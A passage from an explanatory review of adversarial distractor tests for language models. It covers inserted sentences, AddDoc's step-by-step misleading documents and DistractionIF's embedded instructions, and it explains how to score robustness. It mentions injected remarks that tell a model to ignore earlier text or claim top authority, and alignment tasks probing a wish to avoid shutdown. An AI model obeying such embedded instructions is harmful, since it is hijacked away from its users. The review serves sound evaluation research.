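The other two versions keep the passage and the correct option but replace all three wrong options. *Distractor extraction* takes the new options from the passage. Correct options in RACE do not appear in the passage word for word, so Si and colleagues inserted them into the training passages and trained ALBERT, a successor to BERT, to find them. They inserted nothing into the test passages, so the model could only mark phrases there that looked like answers. From the model's 20 most probable phrases, a program picked three that shared few words with each other and with the correct option. For Everett's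 question it picked "build the ramps", "provide" and "repair the fence, it will be a great place for a skateboard park".

For *distractor generation*, a text-writing model called UniLM learned from existing wrong options to produce new ones. It proposes 50 candidates per question, and a program keeps the three most probable that differ enough from each other. It measures the difference between two options with word sets *A* and *B* by their Jaccard distance, which must exceed 0.5:

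$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"Help the town councilor" and "help design and build the ramps" share two of their eight distinct words, so their distance is 0.75.

Neither method guarantees that a new option is wrong, because a paraphrase of the correct answer could pass both word checks. Si and colleagues therefore had professional annotators answer 50 questions from each version and mark any that had no correct option or more than one. The annotators rejected at most one question per version, though with samples this small the true rate could be as high as 11%. They correctly answered 90% to 96% of the questions they did not reject, and all 50 of the original questions.

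The annotators made 13 errors on the 197 altered questions and none on the 50 originals. Si and colleagues attribute the errors to ordinary misreading, not to the attacks, but this is doubtful because at the same error rate the annotators would have had only about a 3% chance of making none on the originals.

The table shows the accuracy of four models, where guessing would score 25%.

| Version | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
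|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 |
| AddSent | 25.5 | 54.1 | 62.3 | 69.2 |
| CharSwap | 48.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 73.0 |
| Extracted options | 32.9 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
| Generated options | 56.3 | 64.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

Every model lost 34 to 36 points with extracted options and 12 to 15 with generated ones. With AddSent, BERT lost 43 points and ALBERT lost 17. The stronger models resisted inserted sentences much better than BERT, but they lost about as much as BERT when the wrong options were phrases from the passage. ALBERT lost the fewest points to these extracted phrases, even though it had supplied them, which might have put it at a disadvantage.

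With new options, a lower score no longer shows that added text changed the model's answer, because the model is answering a different and perhaps harder question. Extraction also makes the wrong options distinguishable, since they are copied from the passage and the correct one is not. A model trained on such questions could learn to reject any copied option. When Si and colleagues trained models on AdvRACE's attacks, they found that the training largely exploited regularities in the data, and they do not consider it a reliable defence.

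### Documents that offer a shortcut

HotpotQA has 113,000 questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The model gets these two and eight others on similar subjects. One question asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics body, in 1992. The model should first identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, and then look up his award. But if only one of the ten articles mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, the model can skip the first step. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found shortcuts like this in 26 of 50 sampled questions that link two articles through a shared person or thing.

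Their attack, AddDoc, adds a document in which the same shortcut leads to a wrong answer. For example, the singer Sachin Warrier once worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and the question is where that company has its headquarters. The answer is Mumbai. The attack works as follows:

1. Copy the document that contains the answer and replace the answer with a similar word, here "Delhi". If no similar word is suitable, use a random answer from the dataset.
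2. Replace the copy's title with that of a random article, here "Valencia Street Circuit". Without this step the copy would say that Tata has its headquarters in Delhi, which contradicts the correct answer. If the title of the other necessary document occurs in the copy, replace that too.
3. Add a real document that mentions the new title, so that a model cannot recognise the fake by a name that appears nowhere else.
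4. Remove an original unhelpful document for each new one, which keeps the total at ten.

The result describes Valencia Street Circuit as an Indian technology company based in Delhi. This is absurd but compatible, because it isn't about Warrier's employer. A model that only matches the word "headquartered" now has two possible answers.

Jiang and Bansal tested a model similar to BiDAF and a two-step version that calculates at each step how much weight to give each word of the question. They also trained a version of each to mark the sentences that contain the evidence. The table shows EM with four misleading documents for each document that contains the answer.

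| Model | Original | AddDoc | AddDoc, after training on such documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| One-step, marks evidence | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Two-step | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step, marks evidence | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

When the one-step model also learned to mark the evidence, it lost 9.1 points instead of 15.7, presumably because it then had to find the first fact as well as the second. Learning to mark the evidence did not help the two-step model until that model had also trained on misleading documents. In 96.3% of the one-step model's failures, its answer overlapped with an added document. Jiang and Bansal read 50 altered examples and found nothing that contradicted the correct answer.

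These losses understate the effect on questions that have a shortcut. Up to 21% of the questions ask for a comparison, such as whether two people are the same age, and AddDoc leaves them unchanged. Others can be answered from one document. For example, an article on *The Babadook* names its producers and says it was Jennifer Kent's first film as a director, so no compatible document can mislead a model that reads this article properly.

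AddDoc had no effect on the language models that Bhuiya and colleagues tested five years later, but this does not prove that those models combined the two facts. On questions where one of the two necessary documents was missing, Llama-2-13B still scored 44.2 F1, compared with 68.7 on a set with both. If an attack leaves a model's score unchanged, the model may still be using a shortcut that the attack does not block.

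The number of misleading documents also matters. Bhuiya and colleagues' false lines of reasoning each take up two paragraphs. GPT-3.5's F1 score fell by 20.6 points with one false line and by 35.4 with two. GPT-4's score fell by 14 points with two, even though GPT-4 had helped to write them. The second line lowered GPT-3.5's score less than the first, although the two tests used different questions.

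*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) measures this pattern in long prompts, replacing more and more of the other passages with misleading ones while the total length stays the same. If Acc(*p*) is the accuracy when a share *p* of these passages is misleading, the part of the loss caused by the first tenth is

$$\text{drop ratio} = \frac{\text{Acc}(0) - \text{Acc}(0.1)}{\text{Acc}(0) - \text{Acc}(1)}$$

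The paper reports that the first tenth of the misleading passages generally causes a disproportionate share of the loss, which puts the ratio above the 0.1 expected if every passage did equal harm. A designer can therefore get a strong test from a few misleading documents, but cannot estimate the effect of one document by dividing the total loss by the number of documents.

### Random documents, old chats and hard negatives

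*Lost in the Noise* describes a test set that covers eleven datasets and goes beyond reading comprehension. It has 2,766 questions or tasks in each of four conditions: the prompt contains no distractor, an unrelated document, an unrelated chat history, or a *hard negative*, which is text that seems relevant but does not help with the task.

The table shows simple averages of the published scores for seven reasoning models from 2025. The "alignment" tasks test for social bias and for undesirable attitudes such as a wish to avoid being shut down. In the tool tasks, a model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline.

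| Task | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about retrieved documents | 69.3 | 61.7 | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| Mathematics, science and logic | 62.6 | 53.3 | 54.6 | 49.8 |
| Alignment | 84.9 | 72.9 | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| Tool use | 51.5 | 41.0 | 35.4 | 29.0 |

Hard negatives lowered scores the most in every group, but the gap between them and the other types varied greatly. On questions about retrieved documents, they lowered scores by 29 points, compared with about 8 for random documents. On the alignment tasks, they lowered scores hardly more than an unrelated chat did.

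Chats were especially harmful to some models in the tool tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the shop tasks fell from 74.8 to 40.0 with a random chat, but only to 70.4 with a random document. These tasks are themselves conversations, so the model may have treated the old chat as part of the current one. Chats also differ from documents in length and format, so the larger drop may not be due to their content.

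"Hard negative" also covers several kinds of text. For the retrieval questions, hard negatives are misleading documents from the original datasets. For most other tasks, they are text that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on the theme of the question. A larger drop in one row of the table may therefore reflect better distractors as much as weaker ability.

Not all models followed the average. On MultihopRAG, whose questions combine several news articles, hard negatives lowered the scores of five of the seven models to between 26 and 33, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.3 and gpt-oss-120b 72.4. Those two were the only models run on the Together AI service, so a difference in set-up could partly explain the gap.

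The paper's largest fall, 80.6% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, depends on the method of averaging. The published averages are harmonic means, which depend most on the lowest scores. This model's score on the shop tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which pulled its harmonic mean down from 32.4 to 6.3. Its simple average fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

On a test of social bias, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7, according to the paper's own table. The paper wrongly cites these falls as evidence that random text can make models misaligned. With random documents, the two models still scored 90.0 and 87.0.

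*Sieve and Sage* (2026) separates misleading documents into more types, changing one document at a time in a set that contains the answer. Accuracy fell clearly when the changed document was unanswerable, conflicting or adversarial, but less clearly when it negated the facts. A negated document still names the correct answer, so a model that relies on it can still answer correctly, as in Cao and colleagues' test without a fake answer.

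Unlike all the retrieval tests above, the test described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) does not include the answer in the prompt. The model answers factual questions from memory, first without documents and then with related documents that do not contain the answer. The documents lowered scores by 30% to 40%, and by 10% after the model was trained on examples with such documents.

Similar training failed in *Lost in the Noise*. When Qwen3-4B learned from examples with distractors, its harmonic mean score with hard negatives fell from 24.6 to 16.7. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the useful text raised it to 33.4.

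### Instructions inside the text

A distractor can also be an instruction. Suppose a user asks for a translation of an email that contains the words "output as JSON". The model should translate those words with the rest of the email, but it may obey them instead. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a test set that measures how often models make this mistake.

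Each item has a text with three embedded remarks and one real instruction, such as to translate the text, polish it or extract information from it. The remarks come from a list of more than 40 and include requests for a fixed number of words or an explanation suitable for a child. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the texts and worked the remarks in as editing notes, forwarded messages or leftovers from a web page. The real instruction appears in the same message as the text, in a later message, or in the system prompt, where a developer sets a model's general task.

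GPT-4o marks each reply on five criteria: whether the model did the task, whether it ignored each of the three remarks, and whether the format is right. A reply must meet all five to pass. Without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rates of the Qwen3 models fell from 66.0% for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion).

All-or-nothing marking makes this difference look larger than it is on any one criterion, much as worst-of-k scoring magnifies small error rates. If the five criteria are equally hard and independent, an overall pass rate of 66.0% corresponds to about 92% on each criterion, and 37.6% to about 82%. The largest model would then fail each criterion about twice as often as the smallest.

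The effect of size also varies by setting. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters that use all their parameters for every word, but raised the scores of the three that use only some at a time, including the largest. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of this design from the effect of size. The leading commercial models generally did better than the others, though none was fully robust.

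To explain why larger models did worse, Su and colleagues compared the perplexity of correct replies with that of replies that obeyed the remarks. For the smallest model, the wrong replies had 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.30, so obeying the remarks was nearly as natural a continuation as ignoring them. However, the wrong replies all came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and larger models of the same family may assign them lower perplexity because their own output is similar.

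A small model may also pass because it does not recognise a remark as a request. A designer could check this by putting the same request in the user's own instruction. If the model ignores it there too, passing the test is not evidence that it can tell data from instructions.

Compatibility needs a different definition for embedded instructions, because an instruction is neither true nor false and so cannot contradict the answer. The test should be whether the user would want the model to follow it. This is clear when the user asks for a translation, but if someone asks for help with a draft that contains the note "keep this under 200 words", an assistant might reasonably comply. Su and colleagues checked that each item's marking criteria fitted its text and model answer. A further check would be to ask people which instructions they would follow.

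The list also mixes innocent remarks with ones that are closer to attacks. Su and colleagues describe them all as harmless noise, but one tells the model to ignore everything above it, and another falsely claims the highest authority. Scoring the two kinds separately would show whether a model responds too readily to innocent remarks or is too easy to hijack.

Reinforcement learning on 2,000 new items, all with the instruction and the text in one message, raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 54.0% to 66.0% on items of that kind and from 60.0% to 75.5% on items with the instruction in the system prompt. Scores on two general tests of following instructions did not fall. The same procedure produced the training and test items, so the gain may be smaller with other kinds of remarks.

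### Three abilities, one score

To reject a near match, such as the document about Valencia Street Circuit, a model has to compare the document's details with the question. It only has to leave an unrelated chat out of its reasoning. An embedded instruction may be relevant and may even accurately express what its writer wants, but the model has to distinguish that writer from the person whose instructions it should follow.

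A model can pass one test by using a strategy that makes it fail another. For example, a model that ignores all documents and answers from memory will do well when the documents are unhelpful, as in the AliceAI test, but badly when the documents contain the answer.

The abilities may not be independent. Before a question about a country, Kukreja and colleagues added sentences about mechanics, another country, or a different fact about the same country. In all three cases, the attention heads they had linked to interference attended to the added text, and the correct answer became less likely. Irrelevant text and near matches may therefore do harm partly through the same mechanism, at least in the small models they studied.

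Even so, an average over different distractors can hide large differences between models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same simple average with hard negatives, 57.0 and 57.1. But DeepSeek-R1 leads by 57.3 to 44.8 on the three sets of questions about retrieved documents, while Gemini leads by 83.2 to 41.4 on competition mathematics. The overall figure would not help someone choose a model to search company files.

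An average can also cancel out opposite trends. With hard negatives, the three smallest models in *Lost in the Noise* lost 36% to 45% of their simple average score, while the other four lost 21% to 29%. In DistractionIF, the smallest Qwen3 model did better than the largest. The models and settings differ, but if both patterns hold more widely, a combined score could show no effect of size. The combined score would also depend on how many items of each kind the designer included. AdvRACE's average similarly depends on its mix of attacks. It gives spelling errors the same weight as inserted sentences and leaves out word replacement and paraphrasing, two attacks that did not work well on RACE.

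*MUDDLE* (2026), a test with long documents containing text and images, treats documents on the same topic and random documents as separate conditions. A designer could extend this by testing each question with a near match, an unrelated text and an embedded instruction in turn, keeping their length and position the same. A version with no added text would provide a baseline, and scores for each condition would show which ability the model lacks.

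## How to read and compare robustness scores

### Two scores for BERT on AddSent

Wang and colleagues report that BERT scored 46.8 EM on AddSent, while Cao and colleagues report 57.8. The two BERT models had almost the same EM on ordinary SQuAD, 81.2 and 80.9, so the 11-point difference is unlikely to come from the models.

The likely cause is that Cao and colleagues took a plain average over all the passages instead of using worst-of-*k* scoring. Neither paper states its scoring rule, but their BiDAF results allow a check.

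Hugging Face's *Adversarial Examples for SQuAD*, a public copy of the test sets, has 3,560 rows for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent. Cao and colleagues also report 3,560 AddSent examples. The files include both unaltered passages, which keep their SQuAD identifiers, and altered ones, which have an extra label for the crowdworker. If each of the 1,000 sampled questions appears once with its original passage, AddOneSent has 787 altered passages and AddSent has 2,560. In that case, 213 questions would have no approved distractor and the other 787 would have about 3.3 each.

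These counts predict what a plain average would be. Jia and Liang measured 75.5 F1 for the single BiDAF model on the original passages and 45.7 with AddOneSent. Suppose the model also scored 75.5 on the 213 questions without a distractor. Its average *x* on the other 787 then follows from

$$0.213 \times 75.5 + 0.787x = 45.7, \qquad x \approx 37.6$$

If the other approved sentences are about as hard, the plain average over AddSent's rows should be

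$$\frac{1000 \times 75.5 + 2560 \times 37.6}{3560} \approx 48$$

Cao and colleagues report 49.2 for their BiDAF, which is close to this prediction and far above the 34.3 that Jia and Liang found by counting only the worst answer to each question. Wang and colleagues report 32.0 for a BiDAF with a lower ordinary score of 70.6. Their model kept 45% of its ordinary F1, as did Jia and Liang's. So it is very probable that Wang and colleagues counted worst answers and that Cao and colleagues averaged all the rows, more than a quarter of which were unaltered.

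According to the dataset card, AddSent does not query the model. That is true of the stored sentences but not of the full procedure, which picks the sentence that most confuses the model, as described in the Hugging Face loading script. The files can't contain this choice in advance because it depends on which model is being tested. Researchers have to run their model on every row, group the rows by question and keep the lowest score in each group.

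A plain average would be even more misleading for AddOneSent, because 1,000 of its 1,787 rows are unaltered. It would give the single BiDAF model a score of about 59 instead of 45.7.

### Points lost and share kept

Even with one scoring rule, there are several ways to measure a model's robustness. The table gives F1 scores for five of Jia and Liang's sixteen models, with the points each lost under AddSent and the share of its ordinary score that it kept.

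| Model | Original | AddSent | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 49% |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 45.8 | 43% |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 59% |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 37.8 | 31.5 | 55% |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 46% |

Logistic regression lost the fewest points of the sixteen models, but it also started with the lowest score. The share of its original score that it kept is only slightly higher than the BiDAF ensemble's. It ranks tenth by that measure and last by AddSent score.

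For someone choosing a model to use on such passages, the AddSent score matters most, because it measures how often the model still answers correctly. The other two measures help explain why a score is low. The model may have been weak even without the inserted sentences, or it may have lost most of a good score when they were added, as the BiDAF ensemble did.

In multiple-choice tests, the share kept also has to allow for guessing. A model that guesses on every question keeps 100% of its score and has shown no robustness at all. If *c* is the score expected from guessing, a fairer measure is

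$$\text{share kept above chance} = \frac{\text{Adv} - c}{\text{Acc} - c}$$

On AdvRACE, BERT's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 32.9% when the wrong options came from the passage. It kept 48% of its original accuracy, but only 18% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

Ranking the models by AddSent score instead of original score moves the two versions of Mnemonic Reader up to the top, the BiDAF ensemble from third place down to twelfth, and Dynamic Chunk Reader from fifteenth up to eighth. Rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It is 0.45 between the original and AddSent scores, or 0.33 without logistic regression, which is last in both rankings. It is 0.94 between the AddSent and AddOneSent scores.

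Thirteen of the sixteen models score within 6 points of each other on the original passages, so small differences can move a model several places in the ranking. The correlation would probably be higher across a wider range of models, so the low value here doesn't mean that ordinary accuracy and robustness are nearly unrelated in general.

### Unaltered questions and earlier mistakes

The AddSent average includes questions for which no distractor passed review. If there are 213 of these, and the BiDAF ensemble scored its usual 80.0 on them, its score on the other questions was

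$$\frac{34.2 - 0.213 \times 80.0}{0.787} \approx 21.8$$

The ensemble would then have lost about 58 points on questions that had a distractor, instead of the published 45.8. The correction is approximate, because questions without a usable distractor may be easier or harder than the rest. But a model that failed on every altered passage would have scored about 17 overall. Two test sets with equally strong distractors can therefore give different scores just because one has more unaltered questions.

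Another choice is whether to count questions the model already got wrong without a distractor. Jia and Liang left these out when they studied the causes of failure. Excluding them is sensible for finding out what the distractor did, but it changes the percentage.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly on the original passages. With distractors, it still answers 300 of those 800 correctly and gets 40 of the other 200 right. The same answers therefore give an adversarial accuracy of 34% (340/1,000), a share of original accuracy kept of 42.5% (340/800), and a survival rate among originally correct answers of 37.5% (300/800).

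The survival rate is a poor basis for comparing models, because each model is judged on a different set of questions. A weak model may have answered only the easiest questions correctly, such as those whose wording appears in the passage, and Jia and Liang found that models resist distractors better on these questions. A fairer comparison uses only questions that both models answered correctly before the insertion. This leaves out the harder questions, so the ordinary adversarial scores are still necessary.

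### Sampling error

Jia and Liang tested 1,000 questions, while Blohm and colleagues ran their slower search on 200. With another random sample, the scores would have been slightly different. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin is about 1.96 times the standard error. For a score near 50%, it is 6.9 points with 200 questions and 3.1 points with 1,000. These margins are, if anything, slightly too wide for F1, because F1 gives partial credit and so varies no more than an all-or-nothing score with the same average.

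Jia and Liang argue that 1,000 questions are enough because the effects are large. That many questions are enough to establish the BiDAF ensemble's loss of 45.8 points, but not to rank the single Mnemonic Reader, which scored 46.6, above the ensemble version, which scored 46.2.

Treating AddSent's 3,560 rows as separate questions overstates the precision of a score, because many rows share a question and nearly all of their text. The calculated margin of error would be about 1.6 points instead of 3.1.

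When two models answer the same questions, a *paired comparison* is more precise than comparing two separate averages. It looks at the questions on which the models differ. Let *b* be the share that only model A answers correctly and *c* the share that only model B does. The difference between their scores is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

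Suppose A scores 45% and B scores 42%, with *b* at 8% and *c* at 5%. The table gives the 95% margin around the 3-point difference.

| Comparison | 200 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Each model has its own random sample | ±9.7 | ±4.3 |
| Both models answer the same questions | ±5.0 | ±2.2 |

With 1,000 shared questions, the margin excludes zero, so A's lead is probably real. With separate samples, the lead could easily be due to chance. Shared questions make the comparison more precise because both models get 87% of them either both right or both wrong. The number of easy questions in the sample affects both scores equally, so it does not affect the difference.

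The same method can compare one model's scores with and without a distractor. It requires the model's answer to each question, so researchers should publish those answers along with the averages. For worst-of-*k* scores, results should be paired by question, with all versions of a question treated as one unit.

### A controlled test on one question

Comparing AddAny with AddSent cannot separate the effects of word pool, grammar and selection. A designer can separate them by testing every word pool in both grammatical and ungrammatical text, each with and without selection.

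For example, suppose the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the answer is "Prague". Every inserted text has ten words and goes at the end of the passage. None contains a fake answer, since that would introduce another factor. One word pool has common words that are not in the question, and the other has those words plus the question's own.

| Word pool | Grammatical sentence | Same words, shuffled |
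|---|---|---|
| Common words | "The man saw people walk home after the long day." | "long the saw after man day people home the walk" |
| Common and question words | "Tesla saw people move to the city in May 1880." | "to May city Tesla in people 1880 saw the move" |

The designer prepares 20 texts of each of the four kinds. The shuffled strings use the same 20 sets of words as the sentences. The model first answers the question with one text of each kind, which the designer picked at random in advance. It then answers with each of the 20 texts separately, and only its worst answer for each kind counts. These two tests for each of the four kinds, plus the original passage, make nine conditions.

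Two of the conditions with a randomly picked text are controls. The sentence about the man walking home is a *neutral sentence*, because it has nothing to do with the question. Its shuffled version is an *unoptimised string*, which no one chose for its effect on the model. These comparisons separate the factors:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Original passage and neutral sentence | The effect of adding any ten-word sentence |
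| Neutral sentence and its shuffled version | Grammar, with common words |
| Tesla sentence and its shuffled version | Grammar, with question words |
| Neutral sentence and Tesla sentence | Words from the question |
| One random text and the worst of 20 of the same kind | Selection |

The neutral sentence is necessary because even harmless changes can lower a score. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, added one filler word, such as "really" or "actually", to each question, and BERT's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 75.6 to 69.5. They changed the question, so the size of the effect may not carry over to changes in the passage. But a designer who compares a distractor only with the original passage will attribute the whole drop to the distractor's content, including any part that a neutral sentence would also have caused.

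Selection needs a control too, because worst-of-*k* scoring lowers the score even with harmless texts. Suppose selection lowers accuracy from 88% to 80% with neutral sentences and from 75% to 50% with Tesla sentences. Twenty tries cost 8 points in one case and 25 in the other, so selection took 17 more points when it had question words to work with. In general, this extra loss is

$$(\text{Acc}_{Q,1} - \text{Acc}_{Q,20}) - (\text{Acc}_{C,1} - \text{Acc}_{C,20})$$

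where *Q* and *C* are the pools with and without question words, and the number is how many texts the attacker tries.

The randomly picked texts give the best measure of the effect of grammar. The worst sentence and the worst shuffled string will often contain different words, so comparing them would mix the effects of grammar and vocabulary. The designer should also check length in tokens, since a model may split a rare name into several pieces.

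One question gives only nine right or wrong answers, so the designer would have to repeat the procedure on perhaps 1,000 questions, with new texts for each. Every question appears in every condition, so any two conditions can be compared question by question.

*MORABLES* (2025) uses a partly similar design for a test in which a model picks the moral of a fable, applying several alterations singly and in combination. GPT-4o chose correctly for 84.0% of the original fables, 82.2% with different characters, 81.0% with added adjectives and 79.8% with a tautology at the start. Combining alterations caused the largest losses, up to 12.3% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Only the separate results show that changing the characters alone has little effect.

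The published margins for these scores, such as ±0.9 for different characters, are standard deviations over three runs. They measure how much GPT-4o's score varies across repeats of the same test, but not how much it would vary with other fables.

### Recent scores on the 2017 test sets

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report the highest recent result. After further training, their ELECTRA-base model scored 89.89 EM on AddSent and 90.73 on ordinary SQuAD. They found that a mix of 80% ordinary and 20% adversarial training data worked best, and they added a method that teaches the model to distinguish names. By their count, this closed 94.9% of the gap between the two tests, reducing it from 16.56 points to 0.84.

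This result shows at most that a small model can learn to handle AddSent's distractors when it is trained for them. The score may be too high if it is a plain average over the rows, because more than a quarter of the passages have no distractor. The model's ordinary score also rose by 5.3 points, whereas training on distractors slightly lowered the ordinary score in Jia and Liang's experiment. Better training could explain the rise, but so could an overlap between training and test questions, which could also make the robustness score too high.

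Overlap is a particular risk with AddSent because the Hugging Face copy has only validation rows. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of these rows to training, then for a test row whose question has four rows, there is about a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) that the model has trained on another version of the same passage with the same answer. Splitting by question avoids this, and splitting by Wikipedia article is safer still.

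The old sets remain in use. *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025), which compares fine-tuning methods, tests on AddSent and AddAny, along with the three sets that Liu and colleagues used. It reports about 1,000 examples for AddSent. If such a file has only one version of each question, someone has already chosen the distractor, and the score is not the worst case for the model being tested. The problem is worse for AddAny, because its strings transfer poorly to other models.

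There seems to be no reliable published score on AddSent or AddOneSent for any leading language model of 2025 or 2026, and such a score would be hard to interpret. Jia and Liang released their data in 2017, and the SQuAD passages and answers had been public since 2016. A model's training data, if it includes large amounts of web text, may contain the questions, the answers and even the distractors. A model can also answer correctly using facts from its training data, even if that data didn't include the test. For example, one AddSent question is about the day the Super Bowl in the passage was played, and the distractor gives a date for the "Champ Bowl". A model trained on text that gives the date of Super Bowl 50 could answer correctly without using the passage.

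Memorizing test answers raises a model's scores both with and without distractors, and narrows the gap between them. Suppose a model would score 90% on passages it has never seen and 60% when distractors are added to them. If it has memorized the answers to half the questions and gives them with or without distractors, its scores become 95% and 80%. The drop shrinks from 30 points to 15, so the model looks more robust even though it reads no better.

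This makes a high score doubtful, but it isn't evidence that a particular model has memorised the test. To check, a designer could ask the questions without the passages, or replace the correct answer throughout each passage with a new one. A model that still answers "Prague" after "Vienna" has replaced it throughout the passage is not answering from the passage. Low scores are easier to trust, since having seen the answers would normally raise a score.

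### Do adversarial scores predict performance in use?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue against replacing ordinary tests with adversarial ones. They say an adversarial test guarantees that current models do badly but obscures the abilities it should measure. They trace the faults of ordinary tests to poor design, unreliable labels, too few examples and the handling of social bias, and argue that making the examples adversarial fixes none of these.

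Their objection applies most directly to tests whose examples were chosen because a model failed on them. Later work in 2021 supported this part of the objection by showing that such filtering can change the ranking of models. The objection applies less to AddOneSent, because its sentences were chosen without using a model's output. But AddOneSent is still designed to pair every question, if possible, with a near copy of that question, which ordinary documents rarely contain.

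Jia and Liang argue for adversarial tests on the grounds that ordinary tests contain too few questions on which word matching fails, which makes them too lenient on models that match words. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) defend a different kind, in which people keep writing new examples against the latest models so that the test does not go out of date.

Sen and Saffari's results partly support the claim that ordinary tests are lenient. A program that reads only the question's first word and returns the first matching name or date in the passage scored 30.0 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, where BERT scored 75.6. On Natural Questions, BERT kept 68% of its F1 when given only the first word of each question. They also found that models answered unanswerable questions more often when the passage shared many words with the question. These passages had no inserted distractors, so the reliance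 on shared words that AddSent exploits also causes errors on unaltered text.

Ordinary scores do not reliably predict performance on other datasets either. The BERT model that Sen and Saffari trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 48.7 on Natural Questions, 46.7 on TriviaQA, 41.1 on NewsQA and 20.2 on QuAC. Part of this drop is due to harder tests, since even the model trained on QuAC scored only 33.3 on QuAC.

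Much of the disagreement comes down to how often a model will meet misleading text. If a share *q* of the passages in use contain distractors like those in the test, expected accuracy is roughly

$$(1-q) \times \text{Acc} + q \times \text{Adv}$$

The ReasoNet ensemble scores higher than the single Mnemonic Reader on the original passages (81.1 to 78.5) but lower on AddOneSent (49.8 to 56.0). If a fraction *q* of questions resemble AddOneSent's and the rest resemble the originals, Mnemonic Reader becomes the better choice when *q* exceeds about 30%. Since about a fifth of AddOneSent's questions have no distractor, this threshold corresponds to distractors in roughly 23% of passages. AddOneSent is the right set for this calculation because its distractors, like text that misleads by accident, were not selected against the model.

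A program that reads single encyclopedia paragraphs will probably stay far below that share. Wu and colleagues found losses of at most about 3% on passages that ordinary Wikipedia users had edited. A system that searches a company's files may exceed that share, because a search for one contract also returns similar contracts with other names and dates. If someone might try to deceive the system by putting distractors in documents they control, AddSent's worst-case score is more relevant.

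The formula also assumes that distractors in real use are as misleading as those in the test, which no calculation can establish. To find out, researchers would have to run the same models on an ordinary test, on an adversarial test and in a working system, then see which test score better predicts the errors users encounter.
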